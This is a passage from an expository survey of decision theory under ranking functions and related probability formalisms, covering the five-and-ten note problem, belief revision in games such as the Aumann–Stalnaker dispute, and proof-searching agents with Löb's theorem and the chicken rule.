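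An agent that applied the formula to its own choice would have to be careful about which ranks it added. Let the regret be 0 for getting $10, 1 for $5 and 5 for nothing, and use the sound ranking. As with any ranking, an act gets the lowest total among its worlds.

| World | Regret | Rank | Total | Rank given the act | Total given the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take 5 and genuine | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
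| Take 5 and worthless | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Take 10 and genuine | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Take 10 and worthless | 5 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 8 |

With the ordinary ranks, the total is 1 for taking the $5 and 2 for taking the $10. The $5 has the lower total only because the agent disbelieves that it will take the $10, so the agent is treating its certainty about what it will do as a reason to do it. With ranks conditional on each act, the total is 1 for the $5 and 0 for the $10, so taking the $10 is better. Spohn's ban on beliefs about the acts an agent is now deciding on would prevent the mistake, because the agent would have only the conditional ranks.

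The formula also measures only how far an act falls short of the best outcome, while Giang and Shenoy's rule has a second number for how far it stays above the worst. If "genuine" and "worthless" both had rank 0 given that the agent takes the $10, the act's total would be 0, the same as for a certain $10. An agent that relied on this total alone would behave like Dubois and Prade's optimist.

Spohn (2025), in *Rank-based decision theory and conditional deontic logic*, modifies Giang and Shenoy's theory to connect it with conditional deontic logic, the logic of what one ought to do under given conditions. He hopes the result will be useful in legal theory. He calls their theory the only proposal so far for extending ranking theory to decisions. Pearl's rule is an earlier attempt at this, though Pearl derived it from approximate probabilities and gave no axioms for preferences.

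A better way of combining ranks with utilities would not correct the ranks. The agent with the spurious ranking would still expect a worthless note if it learned that it had taken the $10. It would need a cashier's report, an experiment or a sound causal network to expect anything else.

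## Adding probabilities to ranks for finer expectations

An agent that uses only ranks can assign the same value to a $10 note with a 0.9 chance of being genuine and one with a 0.2 chance. If it also has probabilities for outcomes that share a rank, it can value the two notes differently and calculate an ordinary expected utility for an act it is sure it will not take.

Suppose the agent is still sure that it will take the $5, but has no settled belief about whether the $10 note is genuine. It thinks the $10 note is four times as likely to be genuine as worthless, whichever note it takes.

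| World | Rank | Weight within the rank |
|---|---|---|
| Take 5 and genuine | 0 | 0.8 |
| Take 5 and worthless | 0 | 0.2 |
| Take 10 and genuine | 2 | 0.8 |
| Take 10 and worthless | 2 | 0.2 |

The weights at each rank add up to 1. To evaluate taking the $10, the agent finds the lowest rank at which it does so, which is 2, and treats the weights there as probabilities:

Expected utility of taking 10 = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

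Since $8 is more than $5, the agent should switch. Using ranks alone, an agent that values $5 at +1 would keep the $5, because Giang and Shenoy's rule values the act at 0.

In *Isaac Levi's Potentially Surprising Epistemological Picture*, Spohn calls this combination of ranks and weights a ranked probability measure. The agent updates it much as it would update ranks alone. If the agent becomes surer of taking the $5, both worlds in which it takes the $10 might move from rank 2 to rank 10, but their weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2, so the expected utility of taking the $10 stays at $8.

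### Conditional probability as the basic notion

Other formalisms also give $8. Spohn (1986), in *The Representation of Popper Measures*, lists four ways to handle conditions with probability 0. Rudolf Carnap required every possible event to have a positive probability, as in the repair tried at the start with agents A and B. Spohn objects that this only avoids the problem, and that it cannot always be done when there are infinitely many possibilities. If a point on a line is picked at random, each point has probability 0. The standard method in mathematics defines conditional probabilities for a whole family of events at once, but it does not determine them when the condition has probability 0, which is the case this agent needs. The other two methods use infinitesimals and Popper functions.

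A Popper function, the Popper measure mentioned earlier, takes conditional probability as basic. It is named after Karl Popper, though Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, also credits Bruno de Finetti and notes that the idea may go back to John Maynard Keynes. It has two main axioms:

- Given any permitted condition, the probabilities obey the usual rules, and the condition itself has probability 1.
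- P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) × P(B | C).

An unconditional probability is a probability given a logical truth. If C is a logical truth, B is "I take the $10" and A is "the note is genuine", the second axiom becomes 0 = P(genuine | take 10) × 0. As before, this equation holds for any value of P(genuine | take 10). A Popper function includes a value from the start, here 0.8, but 0.1 would also satisfy the axioms.

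### A sequence of probability functions

A lexicographic probability system is a list of probability functions in order of priority. To find a probability given some condition, the agent uses the first function that gives the condition a positive probability. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) built a theory of choice on such lists in *Lexicographic probabilities and choice under uncertainty*. Events that have positive probability only in later functions are infinitely less likely than those that have it in earlier ones, but need not be impossible. Halpern suggests thinking of an agent with a main hypothesis about how the world works and a series of fallbacks. The agent moves to the next hypothesis when it observes something its current one ruled out.

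For the two notes, the first function gives the four worlds, in the usual order, probabilities of 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0. The second gives them 0, 0, 0.8 and 0.2. The first function gives "take 10" probability 0, so the agent uses the second for that act.

Spohn proved in 1986 that Popper functions and lists of this kind carry the same information. Each Popper function corresponds to exactly one list in which every function gives probability 1 to some proposition that all the earlier functions give probability 0. When there are finitely many worlds, the list can be built in steps, as in Halpern's proof:

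1. Start with the unconditional probabilities, and find the smallest set of worlds with a total probability of 1. Here it contains the two worlds in which the agent takes the $5.
2. Suppose that the actual world is not in that set. The probabilities given this supposition, 0.8 and 0.2 for the two remaining worlds, form the second function.
3. Repeat until there are no worlds left on which the agent can condition.

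With infinitely many worlds, Spohn's theorem requires countable additivity, which means that the probabilities of an infinite series of mutually exclusive propositions add up to the probability that one of them is true. Halpern shows why with an example due essentially to Robert Stalnaker, in which someone chooses a whole number, favouring none over any other. Given that the number is one of ten particular numbers, each of the ten has probability 1/10. For a list of probability functions to reproduce this, one of them would have to give every whole number the same positive probability, and the total would then exceed 1.

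Some lists also represent preferences that no Popper function can. In another of Halpern's examples, the first function gives two states probability ½ each, and the second gives one of them probability 1. The agent slightly prefers a $1 bet on that state to a $1 bet on the other, but would switch if the other bet paid a cent more. Spohn's theorem excludes such lists because the first function already gives a positive probability to the state that has probability 1 under the second.

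Without the weights, a list of this kind orders worlds as Grove's spheres do. In his survey of ranking theory, Spohn therefore describes AGM revision as the qualitative counterpart of Popper functions. Both lack a general rule for repeated revision, because neither records how far apart the worlds are.

| | Order of worlds only | Distances between worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain belief | AGM revision | Ranking function |
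| With probabilities | Popper function | Ranked probability measure |

### Ranks as powers of an infinitesimal

An infinitesimal, written ε, is a number greater than 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Mathematicians have constructed number systems in which one can calculate with such numbers and divide by them. In such a system, the agent can give the four worlds the probabilities 0.8(1 − ε²), 0.2(1 − ε²), 0.8ε² and 0.2ε², which add up to 1. The usual ratio then works:

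P(genuine | take 10) = 0.8ε² / (0.8ε² + 0.2ε²) = 0.8

Goldszmidt and Pearl define ranks by writing each probability as a polynomial in ε and keeping only the lowest exponent. That exponent is the rank, and the coefficient of its term is the weight. They compare this to an engineer's rounding, though an engineer might keep only the most significant digit of a number, whereas a ranking function keeps only the position of that digit.

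This reading explains the arithmetic of ranks. The sum ε² + ε³ is of order ε², so the rank of "A or B" is the smaller of the two ranks. Multiplying ε² by ε³ gives ε⁵, so multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding ranks.

Halpern proves that when there are finitely many worlds, every lexicographic system has an equivalent infinitesimal probability function, and vice versa. The two are equivalent if they agree about which of any two options has the higher expected utility. The choice of infinitesimal does not matter. With infinitely many worlds, infinitesimal probabilities can represent some states of opinion that no lexicographic system can. Brickhill and Horsten (2016) prove that every probability function in a certain infinitesimal-valued class is infinitesimally close to some Popper function, and that every Popper function is infinitesimally close to some function in the class.

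### Large stakes at higher ranks

All these methods share a cost. Suppose there is a further possibility, that the police are tracing the $10 note and that taking it would lead to a fine of $1 million. The agent gives this world rank 3, one more than the other two worlds in which it takes the $10. A ranked probability measure uses only the weights at rank 2, so the expected utility of taking the note is still exactly $8. If the fine has probability ε³ before any rescaling, infinitesimals give almost the same answer:

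(0.8ε² × 10 − ε³ × 1,000,000) / (ε² + ε³) = (8 − 1,000,000ε) / (1 + ε)

This is only infinitesimally less than 8, and would be even if the fine were a trillion dollars. If the fine had an ordinary probability of 1 in 100,000 given the act, it would reduce the expected utility by about $10. The note would then be worth about −$2, and the agent should leave it. Giving an outcome a higher rank than the others therefore means treating it as negligible however much is at stake.

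In a lexicographic system, higher ranks can still break ties. Under Giang and Shenoy's rule, the agent with the sound ranking was indifferent between a $10 note it believed to be genuine and one guaranteed by the central bank, when $20 was also a possible prize. A lexicographic system compares expected utilities one probability function at a time and decides at the first difference. The ordinary note has expected utilities of $10 and then $0, because the second function covers the case in which the note is worthless. The guaranteed note has $10 and $10, so the agent prefers it, though it would not pay even a cent for the guarantee. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel designed their theory to allow for such preferences, so that an agent need never choose an option that is sometimes worse than another and never better.

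How firmly the agent believes something also stops affecting its choice, except in ties. With the sound ranking, "take 10 and genuine" is the only world at its rank, so its weight is 1 and the note is worth $10. The agent would give up a sure $9.99 for it, whether it believed the note genuine to degree 3 or degree 1. But under Giang and Shenoy's rule, an agent that needed $5 for the bus refused the same note because degree 3 was not firm enough.

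A designer can reduce the problem by using ranks for the agent's act and weights for the state of the note. "Genuine" and "worthless" then have the same rank under each supposition, and the designer gives higher ranks only to outcomes the agent could safely ignore at any stakes it will face.

### What the agent must be given

Each formalism needs the odds for the rejected act as an input, though in a different form.

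| Formalism | What the agent must have beforehand |
|---|---|
| Popper function | Probabilities of the outcomes given each act, including acts of probability 0 |
| Lexicographic system | A list of probability functions and their order |
| Infinitesimal probability | An exponent and a coefficient for each world |
| Ranked probability measure | A rank for each world and a probability function for each rank in use |

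None of the axioms determines which weights are right. Suppose the agent swaps the weights of the two worlds in which it takes the $10, giving 0.2 to "genuine" and 0.8 to "worthless". It still thinks the note has a 0.8 chance of being genuine, because it is sure it will leave the note where it is. But the expected utility of taking the note falls to $2, so it keeps the $5. This is a spurious expectation in numerical form, and it satisfies all the axioms.

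The remedy is again independence, and an agent with grounds for assuming it should use the same weights for both acts. For the agent at the beginning of the report, those weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so taking the note is worth $9, a value that its ordinary probabilities could not determine.

### Whether belief is a kind of probability

Spohn devised ranked probability measures, but he does not accept them as an account of belief. In such a measure, everything the agent disbelieves has probability 0 until the agent supposes or learns something. Believing a proposition even to degree 1 therefore means giving it probability 1, or infinitesimally less on the other reading. Spohn objects, as before, that he would not bet his life on most of his beliefs. He adds that many philosophers explain what subjective probabilities are by their connection to betting, which this combined account breaks.

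Lowering the required probability brings back the lottery paradox. Michael Titelbaum's chapter in *The Open Handbook of Formal Epistemology* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2019) discusses the Lockean thesis, on which believing something means giving it a probability above some threshold. The earlier lottery with 100 tickets ruled out a threshold of 0.95, and one with 10,000 tickets rules out 0.999. No fixed threshold below 1 works for every lottery, unless it is only infinitesimally below 1. Avoiding the paradox by raising the threshold therefore requires the near-certainty that Spohn finds implausible.

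He recommends what he calls methodological separatism, which means developing the theories of belief and probability independently until someone gives a convincing account of how they are related. He grants that this position is harsh, since having two unrelated descriptions of the same mind would be disturbing, and says he would be glad to be corrected. Kern-Isberner and colleagues take the same approach.

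Goldszmidt and Pearl defend the infinitesimal reading as an approximation. They concede that many small probabilities never add up to a strong argument under this reading, as the lottery shows. They consider this a reasonable trade-off for beliefs that include all their consequences, because everyday chains of reasoning are short and most everyday decisions have low stakes. This is a fair defence for a choice between two banknotes, but not for a choice that carries a small risk of a $1 million fine.

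Richard Jeffrey's solution was to do without belief and use only probabilities, giving every possibility a probability above 0. Spohn admires the elegance of this view but finds it incredible that all talk of belief is a mistake. Jeffrey's solution also brings back the earlier repair, under which agent B expected only $1 from a good note.

Levi keeps both notions and connects them by a rule. Each hypothesis h has a probability Q(h) and a number M(h), which is lower the more informative h would be. The agent also has an index of boldness q between 0 and 1. It rejects any of the most specific hypotheses for which

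Q(h) − q × M(h) < 0

Suppose M is 0.5 for both "genuine" and "worthless", and their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. If q is above 0.4, the agent rejects "worthless" and so comes to believe that the note is genuine. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets, each ticket has a 0.01 probability of winning. If M is also 0.01 for each, the difference is never negative, so the agent never concludes that any particular ticket will lose, and the paradox does not arise.

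However, the result depends on which question the agent asks. If it asks only whether ticket 1 will win, and M is 0.5 for each answer, it rejects "ticket 1 wins" as soon as q is above 0.02. Hannes Leitgeb's more recent attempt to reconcile belief with probability also makes beliefs depend on how one divides the possibilities, and Spohn regards this dependence as intolerable.

Separatism also changes the problem of the two notes. If belief does not require a probability near 1, an agent can disbelieve to degree 2 that it will take the $10 and still give that act a probability of 0.01, provided it may have probabilities for its own acts at all. The ratio is then defined, although it may be as misleading as agent B's. The denominator is zero only if the agent gives taking the $10 a probability of 0, in which case it needs a Popper function or a related formalism to calculate the act's expected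 utility.

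## Moves that players are sure they will not make

When a move in a game surprises another player, its result depends on what that player concludes from the surprise, whereas a $10 note is worth the same whether or not anyone expected the agent to take it. Game theorists have therefore applied belief revision directly to moves that a player is sure it will not make.

Players need beliefs about what would follow from moves they are sure they will not make, because a move is rational only in comparison with the alternatives. A player who stops a game to collect $5 has chosen well if going on would have brought $2, but not if it would have brought $10. Stalnaker (1996) observes in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* that deliberation involves reasoning about situations the agent knows will never happen. In a game, a player also has to consider how each possible move would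 affect what others believe.

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole thought games differ from individual decisions because events with probability 0 are irrelevant to a decision, whereas in a game it matters what would happen if a player moved differently. In a note to *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, Stalnaker replies that this contrast comes from how people have formulated the two theories. The example of the agent with the two notes supports his reply, since the agent's whole problem concerns an act with probability 0. In a passage from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, Stalnaker adds that games need no special concept of rationality, because other people's acts are facts about an uncertain world, just as natural disasters are.

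### Plans for revising beliefs

In Stalnaker's models, each player has an ordering of possible worlds, as in Grove's model of revision. This ordering determines what the player would believe after a surprise. Stalnaker adds probabilities in a form equivalent to the lexicographic systems described earlier.

The order is a plan for revising beliefs, and whether a choice is rational can depend on that plan. *Belief revision in games* (Stalnaker 1998) argues that common knowledge of rationality justifies no substantive limits on these plans. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A player can be sure that another is rational and still be disposed to abandon that belief as soon as the other does something unexpected.

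### A game with three moves

Ann and Bob take turns to stop or continue. Ann moves first, Bob second and Ann third, and both always receive the same amount.

| How the game ends | Each player gets |
|---|---|
| Ann stops at the first move | $5 |
| Ann continues and Bob stops | $2 |
| Ann and Bob continue, then Ann stops | $0 |
| Ann, Bob and Ann all continue | $10 |

Backward induction solves such a game by reasoning from the last move to the first. Ann would continue at the last move, because continuing gives her $10 and stopping gives her $0. If Bob expects this, he continues too, since stopping gives him only $2. If Ann expects Bob to continue, she continues at the first move, and both get $10.

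Now suppose both players are sure Ann will stop at the first move. Bob thinks she is rational and believes she expects him to stop, in which case $5 is the best she can get. He also believes she would continue if the game reached her last move. The table gives two rankings Bob might have.

| Ann's first move | What she would do at the last move | Trusting ranking | Suspicious ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
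| Stop | Continue | 0 | 0 |
| Stop | Stop | 3 | 1 |
| Continue | Continue | 2 | 6 |
| Continue | Stop | 5 | 2 |

The numbers come from the sound and spurious rankings of the notes. In both columns, only the first row has rank 0, so Bob's actual beliefs are the same under the two rankings.

Bob believed that Ann was rational and that she expected him to stop, which together imply that she would stop. If she continues, he has to give up at least one of these beliefs. With the trusting ranking, he decides that he was wrong about what she expected, while with the suspicious ranking, he decides that she is not rational and will throw away $10 at the end.

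Suppose Bob values a sure $2 at 0 on Giang and Shenoy's scale, and that Ann knows his ranking.

| After Ann continues | Trusting ranking | Suspicious ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of "Ann continues at the last move" | 0 | 4 |
| Rank of "Ann stops at the last move" | 3 | 0 |
| Value to Bob of continuing | +3 | −4 |
| Bob's move | Continue | Stop |
| What Ann gets by continuing first | $10 | $2 |
| Ann's better first move | Continue | Stop |

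Ann should therefore continue if Bob has the trusting ranking and stop if he has the suspicious one. Even knowing all of Bob's current beliefs would not tell her which to do, because they are the same in both cases. If Bob is trusting and Ann stops, as she is sure she will, her mistake costs each of them $5.

The suspicious ranking is not necessarily spurious. Picking up a banknote does not show that it is forged, but Ann makes both of these moves, so a strange first move may be a real sign of how she will make the last one. Bob must go on trusting her only if he disbelieves "Ann would stop at the last move" more firmly than he disbelieved "Ann continues at the first". His degrees of disbelief are 3 and 2, respectively, in the trusting ranking, and 1 and 2 in the suspicious one.

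### Explaining a surprising move

Several theories specify which explanation Bob should prefer. Stalnaker considers a rationalization principle, on which players interpret a surprising move as rational if they can. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002) develop a similar idea, which they call strong belief. A player strongly believes something if he is certain of it at the start and remains certain as long as the moves he has seen are compatible with it. If Bob strongly believes that Ann is rational, he cannot adopt the suspicious ranking, because a rational Ann would continue if she expected him to continue.

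This reasoning from a past move to the plan behind it is forward induction. It does not always agree with backward induction. In an example from Andrés Perea, which Bonanno (2021), in *Rational play in games*, discusses, the first player can stop and receive 3, or go on to a second stage where both players choose at the same time. The second player reasons differently on each approach:

- Under backward induction, she ignores how the second stage came about. She expects the first player to make the choice that is sensible there, which can earn at most 2, and she replies to that.
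- Under forward induction, she reasons that nobody would give up 3 for at most 2. The first player must be aiming for the 4 that only the other choice can bring, so she replies to that choice instead.

Both approaches predict that the first player will stop, and they differ only on what would have happened otherwise. In the game between Ann and Bob, however, the two rankings differ on how Bob would react, and this leads to different first moves.

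Bob could also revise his beliefs about what Ann wants. Perea (2004), in *Minimal Belief Revision leads to Backward Induction*, assumes that players always believe their opponents are carrying out an optimal strategy, so after a surprising move they revise their beliefs about the opponent's preferences, changing those beliefs as little as possible. For instance, Bob might decide that Ann cares less about $5 than he thought, but still believe that she prefers $10 to nothing. Alternatively, he could treat her move as an accident, from which he could infer little about her next move.

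Stalnaker accepts that such assumptions may be appropriate in some contexts, but denies that they follow from common knowledge of rationality. Bob's suspicion may be unwise, but it doesn't contradict anything he believed about Ann before she moved.

### Beliefs about different players

Stalnaker also considers an assumption of epistemic independence, on which a surprise about one player should not change anyone's beliefs about another. Suppose Carol makes the last move instead of Ann, for the same payoffs, and Bob starts with the suspicious numbers. He disbelieves "Ann continues" to degree 2 and "Carol would stop" to degree 1. Independence requires the ranks to add up, as it did for the notes:

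κ(Ann continues and Carol would continue) = 2 + 0 = 2

κ(Ann continues and Carol would stop) = 2 + 1 = 3

After Ann continues, Bob still believes to degree 1 that Carol will continue. Continuing is then worth +1 to him and a sure $2 is worth 0, so he continues. Ann can work this out and should continue as well.

The argument extends to longer games in which nobody moves twice. Earlier moves, however strange, were made by players who will not move again, so they give a player no reason to doubt the players still to move. Asheim (2022), in *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox*, states the general result for a procedure that eliminates strategies on this basis. If each player moves only once and the game has no relevant ties in payoffs, only each player's backward induction strategy survives. If players move more than once, other outcomes can survive, because even under independence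 Bob can learn about Ann's later moves from her earlier ones.

Independence between players is open to doubt. Ann's move cannot influence Carol's character, but it may be evidence about Carol's character, for example if the same person taught them both to play. Stalnaker (1996) thinks that only a confusion of causes with evidence could motivate a general ban on such inferences.

Bonanno gives a case where assuming that players' choices are independent changes a player's best move. Two players are each expected to choose *a*, and a third moves only if at least one of them has chosen *b*. The third player does not learn who chose *b*. If each choice of *b* has rank 2 and the two choices are independent, both players choosing *b* has rank 4, so the third player believes that only one of them did. But she might reasonably suspect that a hidden common factor led both to choose *b*. If that makes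 it less surprising for both to choose *b* than for only one to, she concludes that both did, and her best move changes.

### The dispute between Aumann and Stalnaker

Robert Aumann proved in 1995 that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward induction outcome. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) presents the theorem for games that have no relevant ties and in which players see every earlier move. The theorem concerns substantive rationality, which means that each player would choose rationally at every point where they could have to move, if the game got there. Stalnaker proved that common knowledge of substantive rationality does not lead to the backward induction outcome.

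Ann and Bob's game can serve as Stalnaker's counterexample. Artemov (2010), in *To believe, or not to believe*, lays out its possible states. In the actual state, everyone knows that Ann stops at the first move, that Bob would stop at the second and that Ann would continue at the third. To check whether a player would be rational at some move, one goes to the closest state in which the game reaches it:

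1. At the first move, Ann knows that Bob would stop. She is rational to stop, since $5 is more than $2.
2. In the closest state where Bob has to move, Ann has surprised him. He no longer knows whether she would continue at the end, so continuing might bring him $10 or nothing. Stopping for $2 is not irrational, because no other move is sure to bring more.
3. In the closest state where Ann has to make the last move, she continues and gets $10.

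Both players are therefore rational at every move, and this is common knowledge, but the game ends at once with $5 each. Aumann would judge the second step differently, because he assesses Bob's choice by what Bob knows in the actual state. In that state Bob knows that Ann would continue at the end, so continuing is sure to bring $10 and stopping for $2 is irrational.

Halpern traced the disagreement to the sentence "if the player were to reach this move, the player would be rational there". Aumann and Stalnaker interpret its "if" differently, and Halpern built a model in which both theorems are true under suitable assumptions. To get Aumann's result, Halpern requires that in the closest state where a player has to move, the player must still rule out every way of continuing the game that he had ruled out before. Bob violates this condition in the second step, when he starts to think that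 Ann might stop at the end. When Bob's beliefs are described with ranks, the trusting Bob satisfies the condition but the suspicious Bob does not.

Stalnaker says that Aumann "equivocates between epistemic and causal" readings of "if" (quoted in Bonanno 2018, *Behavior and deliberation in perfect-information games*). The sentence "Ann would continue if she found herself at the last move" describes how Ann is disposed to act, but it does not settle what Bob would believe about her if he learned that he was wrong about her first move. The two readings differ in the same way as supposing by intervention and supposing by revision, except that here the supposition is about another person.

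Artemov accepts Stalnaker's theorem but not the usual conclusion drawn from it. "Knowledge" normally means something that new information will not overturn, but in the counterexample Bob loses his knowledge of Ann's rationality after one move. Artemov therefore thinks the example shows only that rationality and common belief in rationality are not enough for backward induction. He argues that if knowledge of rationality lasts through the whole game, backward induction follows even when players revise their other beliefs.

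Infinite ranks can represent lasting knowledge of this kind. Let Bob's ranks be 0, ∞, 2 and ∞, in the order of the table above. His disbelief that Ann will continue at the first move is finite, so he can revise it if she does, but nothing she does there can lead him to expect her to stop at the last move. If his disbelief that she would continue at the first move were also infinite, he would have no ranks conditional on her continuing. Stalnaker raises a similar worry in his notes, pointing out that if players could never have false beliefs, they would have no beliefs to revise.

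Artemov has a further objection, based on a game between Holmes and Moriarty. Holmes moves first, and Moriarty stops trusting him after any move that seems irrational. If stopping is the rational first move, Moriarty takes continuing as a sign of irrationality and plays safe, which makes continuing better for Holmes. If continuing is rational, Moriarty keeps trusting Holmes and replies more boldly, which makes stopping better. So players with this revision plan can't have common knowledge of a solution, whereas players who keep trusting each other after an unexpected move reach the backward induction solution.

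### Deliberation without surprise

Giacomo Bonanno avoids the dispute by leaving revision plans out of his models. Game theorists usually describe a player by a strategy, which specifies a choice for every point at which the player might have to move. In *Reasoning about strategies and rational play in dynamic games*, Bonanno points out that a strategy contains hidden assumptions about moves that never come up. His models specify only the moves that the players actually make and the beliefs of each player whose turn comes.

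Bonanno agrees with Levi and Spohn that agents cannot predict their own acts while deliberating, so he requires a player who is still choosing to treat every available move as possible. In *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation* (2020), he argues that the "if" in the player's beliefs can then be the material conditional.

That reading failed because the agent with the two notes, when sure of taking the $5, believes both "if I take the $10, it is genuine" and "if I take the $10, it is worthless". Bonanno's requirement removes the problem. If the agent with the sound ranking suspends judgement about its act, the four worlds have ranks 0, 3, 0 and 3. The agent still believes the first conditional, because it is false only in "take 10 and worthless", which has rank 3. It doesn't believe the second, because that is false in "take 10 and genuine", which now has rank 0.

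Ann compares the $5 with what she thinks will happen if she continues. Bonanno calls a choice irrational only if the player believes that some other choice is certain to bring more. He then assumes that every player who actually moves is rational, has no false beliefs and is certain what each available move would lead to. Ann can still stop under these assumptions, because she may be certain that Bob would stop too.

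Bonanno gets backward induction by adding a condition on what players believe about those who move later. Ann must believe that if she continues, Bob will be rational, correct and certain, and that he will believe the same of her at the last move. She then expects him to continue, so she continues. The theorem covers every finite game in which players see all earlier moves, including games with ties.

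The added condition takes the place of the trusting ranking. Bob has no earlier beliefs about Ann in this model, so nothing she does can surprise him, and he has no plan that could go wrong. This is enough to predict how rational players will act if the condition holds. But it doesn't explain why Bob should trust Ann after a move he was sure she wouldn't make, which is what Ann needs to know if he did have earlier beliefs. A reviewer raised the related worry that a model without hypothetical beliefs might no longer capture how players reason. Bonanno replies that his models include each active player's beliefs about the results of alternative moves, and that these beliefs explain the choice.

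In these models, having no false beliefs does not guarantee being right about a rejected move. Bonanno's example is someone who believes that a vase would break if dropped, because it looks like glass, when it is really plastic. In a game from Fudenberg and David Levine, two players can each stay or leave, and a third player moves only if one of them leaves, without learning which one. The third player has two possible replies. After one, the first player would get 3 for leaving and the second player would get nothing for leaving. After the other, these payoffs are swapped. Each of the first two players stays because they expect the reply that would give them nothing for leaving. They expect different replies, so they cannot both be right about the third player, but since neither leaves, neither finds out who is wrong.

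## When the alternative is logically impossible

Every surprising move in those games was possible, so the other player could revise its beliefs to a world in which the move happened. An agent that knows its own program may have no such world for an action it won't take. A program's output is a mathematical fact, like the result of a multiplication. If the program outputs "take 5", and the agent takes for granted that the program is its own and runs correctly, then there is no possible world in which the agent takes the $10.

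If "I take the $10" is a logical falsehood, it has infinite rank, and ranks conditional on it are undefined. Revising by it would make the agent believe everything, including that the note is both genuine and worthless. Camargo (2026) notes in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* that AGM revision has this result only when the agent accepts a logical falsehood.

Whether the alternative is logically impossible depends on how much the agent counts as logic. Propositional logic covers only how sentences combine through words like "and" and "not", so "my program outputs 'take 10'" is consistent in it. The sentence becomes contradictory once the agent also counts arithmetic and the text of the program as part of its logic.

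Interventions on a causal network still work for an infinitely disbelieved act, because they delete the link between the act and its causes. Here the result is a world where the program outputs "take 5" but the agent's hand picks up the $10. Functional decision theory instead asks the agent to consider a world where the program outputs "take 10". *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which defends that theory, concedes that the theory needs counterfactuals with logically impossible conditions, which philosophers call counterpossibles, and some notion of similarity. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein try to build a decision theory on counterpossibles, once with graphical models and once with a search for proofs.

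### An agent that searches for proofs

*Embedded Agency* describes a simple agent of the proof-searching kind. It faces the original five-and-ten problem, in which both notes are certainly good. It reasons in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which are strong enough to prove facts about programs. It knows its own source code and that of its world, which pays it the value of whichever note it takes. It looks for a proof of a sentence of this form, where x and y can each be $0, $5 or $10:

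If I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y.

The agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof of such a sentence in which x is greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10. To keep the argument exact, suppose the agent can tell whether any given sentence has a proof. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) uses this idealisation for similar agents.

This agent unexpectedly takes the $5 instead of the $10 because of Löb's theorem: if arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S is true", then arithmetic proves S. Let S be the sentence "if I take the 5, I get $5, and if I take the 10, I get $0".

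1. Suppose S is provable.
2. Then the agent finds that S is provable. Since $5 is more than $0, it takes the $5.
3. It receives $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It does not take the $10, so the second half of S, a material conditional with a false first part, is true as well.
5. So if S is provable, S is true. Steps 1 to 4 use only the source code of the agent and its world, so arithmetic can prove this conditional.
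6. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves S.
7. The agent finds that S is provable and takes the $5.

The reasoning is circular but contains no mistake, so the agent cannot get out of it by thinking longer. It can now also prove that it takes the $5, which gives "take 10" an infinite rank. This certainty came from the agent's own deliberation, not from a fixed instruction in its program.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that this agent's design favours the error, since it needs a proof to take the $5 and takes the $10 by default. A fairer agent could search proofs from shortest to longest and act on the first one it found. Here it would take the $10, because the true values of the notes are easy to prove. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they hardly get longer as the world becomes harder to predict, while a proof of the true values does, because it has to account for the complications.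 In a complicated enough world, the agent would find the spurious proof first.

Benson-Tilsen studies an agent that treats its acts alike. For each act, it goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and stores the first one it can prove would follow. It then takes the act with the highest stored payoff. Suppose it tries $5 first for taking the $5. What it does then depends on the payoff it tries first for taking the $10:

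- If it tries $0 first, a proof that it does not take the $10 would let it prove that taking the $10 yields $0. It would store $0 and take the $5. So arithmetic proves "if it is provable that I do not take the $10, then I do not take it", and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent takes the $5.
- If it tries $10 first, the same proof would lead it to store $10 and take the $10. Löb's theorem has nothing to work on, and the agent takes the $10.

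Two agents with the same knowledge of the notes therefore choose differently because they check the payoffs in a different order.

### Acting against any proof about one's own act

Vladimir Nesov proposed a fix. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks, for each act, whether it can prove that it will not perform that act. If it can, it performs the act at once. This is known as "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule.

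If arithmetic proves only truths, the agent never finds a proof that it will not take an act, because it would then take the act and make the proved sentence false. The rule also removes the spurious conditional "if I take the $10, I get $0". Arithmetic proves the true sentence "if I take the $10, I get $10". If it proved the spurious one as well, it would also prove that the agent does not take the $10, and no such proof exists. The agent is left with the true payoffs, so it takes the $10.

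Benson-Tilsen proves that, to guarantee the best act, agents of his type that know only which acts and payoffs are possible must start the list for every act with a payoff at least as high as any they could receive. An agent that does this would immediately perform any act it could prove it would not perform, so the search order has the same effect as Nesov's rule. The theorem assumes that the payoff depends only on the act.

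In a version for ranks, the agent would take any act with infinite rank. It could still disbelieve, to any finite degree, that it would take the $10, which an agent limited to proofs cannot do.

Benson-Tilsen objects that the rule seems to make the agent sabotage its own self-knowledge, and that an agent able to rewrite its program might delete the rule. He also doubts that the rule carries over to probabilities. In the obvious version, the agent takes any act that has probability 0, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences, this might only raise the act's probability to an infinitesimal.

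Real agents also can't check whether a sentence has any proof. *A solution to spurious counterfactuals* describes a version with a finite search. For each act, the agent goes through proofs in order of length until it finds one that gives the act's payoff. If it first finds a proof that it will not perform the act, it performs the act. Suppose the shortest proof of the payoff has length n. Then no proof of length n or less can show that the agent does not perform the act, because the agent would have found that proof and performed the act. The agent therefore learns the act's payoff before it can rule the act out.

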